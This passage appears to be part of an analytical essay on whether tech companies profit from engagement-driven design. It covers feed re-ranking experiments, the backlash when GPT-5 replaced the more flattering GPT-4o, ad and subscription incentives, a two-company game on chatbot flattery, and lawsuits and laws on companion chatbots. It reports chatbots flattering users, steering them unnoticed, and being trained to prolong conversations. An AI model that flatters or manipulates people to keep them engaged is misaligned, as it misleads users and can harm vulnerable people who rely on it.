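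Facebook kept some people on the old feed so it could compare the two versions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new feed raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after six months. The episode shows that a growing company can survive a 5% loss of use, but it's weak evidence that improving well-being is profitable, because Facebook didn't detect any improvement.

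### Feeds re-ranked by outsiders

Researchers have since found a way to change feeds without the platforms' help. Volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts the posts a site sends and hides, reorders or adds posts before the volunteers see them. These trials measure how people use a changed feed, whereas the audit of Twitter's ranking could only simulate one.

Hiding hostile posts can cost a platform advertising revenue. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 742 heavy users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments from about half of them if an algorithm predicted that at least three in ten readers would call the text toxic. This removed 7% of what those users would have seen. Compared with the other users, they spent 9.2% less time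 on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads there. They also saw 6% fewer ads on Twitter.

The participants may have been better off for it. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. People also seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Someone can dislike an insult and still want to see how others reply to it, so what they want in the moment can conflict with what they prefer on reflection.

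A blunter change hurts commercial results even more. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on an Indian platform that replaced personalised posts with random ones. Time spent fell by 35% over a month among active users of Hindi content, while people shared 20% fewer toxic posts. Random delivery also removes harmless posts that a person likes, such as cricket clips and recipes, so most of the lost time may have nothing to do with toxicity.

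Milder re-ranking has had much smaller effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts with partisan hostility or antidemocratic views further down the feed on X. After a week, participants felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. The change in time spent was too small to distinguish from chance. According to ScienceBlog's coverage of the later published version, however, participants spent somewhat less time on X and saw fewer posts.

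The largest trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months around the 2024 American election. The researchers assigned 9,386 people either to their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

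On average, the alternatives reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. Hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform must yet choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. X apparently had room to improve on both, if more time on X is good for business.

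Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the sites, mainly with the feeds that added news or showed posts at odds with political stereotypes. The feed that favoured compassion and demoted outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant decline in reported experience. A company that wants to give values more weight has to choose carefully which ones, because a feed can be better for society but less pleasant for its reader.

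These browser trials all exclude phones, where most people use social media, and they measure minutes or ads seen instead of profit. The outside researchers could rearrange only the few dozen posts that a platform had already sent, so a platform that rebuilt its own ranking might achieve the same benefit at a lower commercial cost. But the platform would apply the change to every user, and nobody knows how the people who write the posts would respond.

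### The users who missed GPT-4o

There are no comparable experiments on chatbots, but OpenAI came close to running one, without a control group, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 flattered people much less. Many users complained that it was cold, and some grieved for GPT-4o as they might for a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

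The backlash shows that some people valued GPT-4o's manner enough to protest, and OpenAI's quick response suggests that it took the risk of cancellations seriously. But the protesters may not have missed the flattery in particular. GPT-4o was also warmer and more playful than GPT-5, and a model can be warm without flattering people. GPT-5 also had a bad first day because the system meant to send hard questions to a stronger model broke down, and subscribers complained about tight message limits.

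OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said that by then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. If that figure refers to everyone who used ChatGPT, it equals about 2% of subscribers, because only subscribers could choose the model and roughly 5% of users paid. Some of those subscribers may have cancelled, but OpenAI has not published how many.

ChatGPT's total number of users kept growing, but more slowly than OpenAI had planned. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google's Gemini surges*, reports 800 million weekly users in December 2025, and Digital Trends reports more than 900 million in October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and still had trouble with subscribers leaving.

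None of these figures isolates the effect of less flattery, because Google released a strong rival model in November 2025 and OpenAI changed its prices, features and models several times. The October 2025 memo's complaint that the safer model wasn't connecting with users is better evidence of lost business, since OpenAI's managers could see their own test results. But the memo reached the public through employees, without a figure for lost users or revenue. To measure any loss, OpenAI would have to give random groups of subscribers a more and a less flattering version of the same model, then compare renewals after six months or a year.

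### Why companies' revenues don't answer the question

OpenAI sells ads, while Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain ad-free. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. This comparison can't show that customers reward a company for refusing ads.

The two companies differ in their models' strengths, their customers, their prices and their number of free users, any of which could explain the difference in sales. A bank that pays for a model to check its code never sees the ads shown to free users, so it has little reason to choose a supplier based on whether it shows ads.

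A company's finances may also be the reason it runs ads. A company with many free users and large computing bills needs ads more than one that earns most of its money from businesses. If the first company then grows more slowly, the ads may not be the cause.

Whether an assistant has ads is also a poor measure of how much weight its company gives to human values. A company could sell ads but keep them out of the assistant's training and have it give honest answers. Training an ad-free assistant on thumbs-up ratings could lead it to praise every subscriber's business plan, whatever its quality.

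Economic models suggest that the source of revenue still matters. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) argues that a platform funded by ads can profit from content that harms its users if it keeps them on the site. A subscription removes this incentive, because people pay less for a product that harms them. The result assumes that users recognise the harm and that nobody joins just because their friends are there.

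In a later simulation based on their Facebook experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that ads earn about as much profit as subscriptions would and leave users better off, since people mind a monthly fee much more than they mind ads. But the simulation holds content quality constant, so it leaves out the harm that the earlier model describes. Neither the simulation nor the earlier model estimates what more honest answers would cost a company.

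A useful comparison would change only the objective's weight on a chosen value in one company's product, then track revenue for at least a year. Meta's experiment with Love reactions made such a change, but its published results cover reactions and the quality of replies, not revenue.

### If one company holds back

Even a company that would like to give values more weight may fear that its users will leave for a rival that doesn't. In an invented market with two chatbot companies, each can either restrain its model or let it flatter. The table gives the yearly profit of company A, then of company B:

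| | B restrains | B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| A flatters | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

If B restrains its model, A earns 12 by flattering and 10 by holding back. If B flatters, A earns 8 by flattering and 5 by holding back. A earns more by flattering whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both flatter and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had held back.

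Companies that compete year after year might restrain each other by threatening to retaliate, much as the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation learned to punish price cuts. With these payoffs, the threat works if each company values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's and switches permanently to flattery once the other does. But unlike the pricing programs, which could see each other's prices, a chatbot company can't see its rival's reward weights, and a friendlier tone in the rival's new model could have an innocent cause.

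The argument depends on users switching to other services. In the trial that hid toxic posts, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, a rise of 22%, mostly on social media such as Reddit. This gives the argument some support, but hiding or replacing ads on Facebook led to little switching. For chatbots, the best evidence is that test users came back more often to the flattering GPT-4o update than to the other candidate versions. This suggests that flattery can attract use, but it doesn't show where the use came from.

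Flattery may also have costs that the table leaves out, such as lost trust, lost business customers, lawsuits and fines. If these total c, a company that flatters earns c less than the table shows. Both companies still flatter if c is below 2, and both hold back whatever the other does if c is above 3. Between 2 and 3, each company does best by copying its rival, so both may keep flattering even though neither would start alone. If c is 2.5, for example, each company earns 5.5 when both flatter and 10 when both hold back, but a company that holds back alone earns 5.

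Everything then depends on how large c is in practice, and the evidence on that is patchy.

### Trust and business customers

Subtle flattery probably loses a company little trust, because people in the studies by Salvi, Cheng and their colleagues often failed to notice when a chatbot was steering or flattering them. The loss can become large once a fault is public, as it did when OpenAI had to withdraw its April 2025 update.

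Competition can also improve a product. Goldman relays a report that Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 because of Google's progress, and postponed OpenAI's advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Fear of losing users thus led the company to delay ads, which many users disliked, though the ads began about ten weeks later. The improvements promised in the Code Red memo included a stronger reasoning model, which would not necessarily give more honest advice.

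Business customers have more power than individual users because they spend more and can test a model before they buy. A law firm that finds invented cases in a draft has good reason to change supplier. That pushes AI companies to train for accuracy, but it may do little for someone who asks the same model about her marriage. Some business customers also want a model to show less restraint in selling, such as a travel site that wants its chatbot to recommend the airline that pays it a commission.

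Advertisers are business customers too, and the pressure they put on platforms seems to fade. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers said they were worried about their ads appearing beside offensive posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that the average price of a thousand ad views there fell from $1.75 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Prices also depend on things like the number of users and the economy, so the researchers treat this only as a hint that advertisers don't react strongly to toxic content.

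### Lawsuits and laws

Legal costs are easier to see. Digital Trends reports that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o. The report it summarises links long conversations with ChatGPT to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, though some cases also involved other companies' models. These links don't prove that the chatbot caused the deaths, and courts may reject some or all of the claims.

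Liability could enter a company's decision as an expected cost. As a rough calculation, suppose each of 13 lawsuits has a 30% chance of costing the company $5 million. The expected cost is $19.5 million, more than the $15 million a year that flattery earned in the earlier bakery example. But Goldman says OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025. A 0.2% increase in that revenue would cover the cost, so damages of this size would deter only behaviour that brings in very little. A single very large award, or thousands of claims, would change the result.

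Legislators have also begun to regulate companion chatbots. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, also requires a procedure for responding to users' thoughts of suicide, and a reminder to take a break at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An early draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that provision.

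The European Union's AI Act goes further in principle. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban would be hard to apply to ordinary flattery, because a regulator would have to show both the manipulation and the significant harm.

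The size of the penalty matters in the two-company game because a company earning $15 million from flattery could pay New York's maximum, about $5.5 million a year, and still profit. A rule has an advantage over voluntary restraint because it also applies to the rival. If both companies must restrain their models and the regulator can check that they do, each makes a profit of 10 instead of 8.

A regulator can see whether a chatbot sends a reminder every three hours, but not whether its developer rewarded longer conversations during training. None of these three laws specifies which signals a company may use as a training reward, so it could send every required reminder and still train its model to keep people talking.
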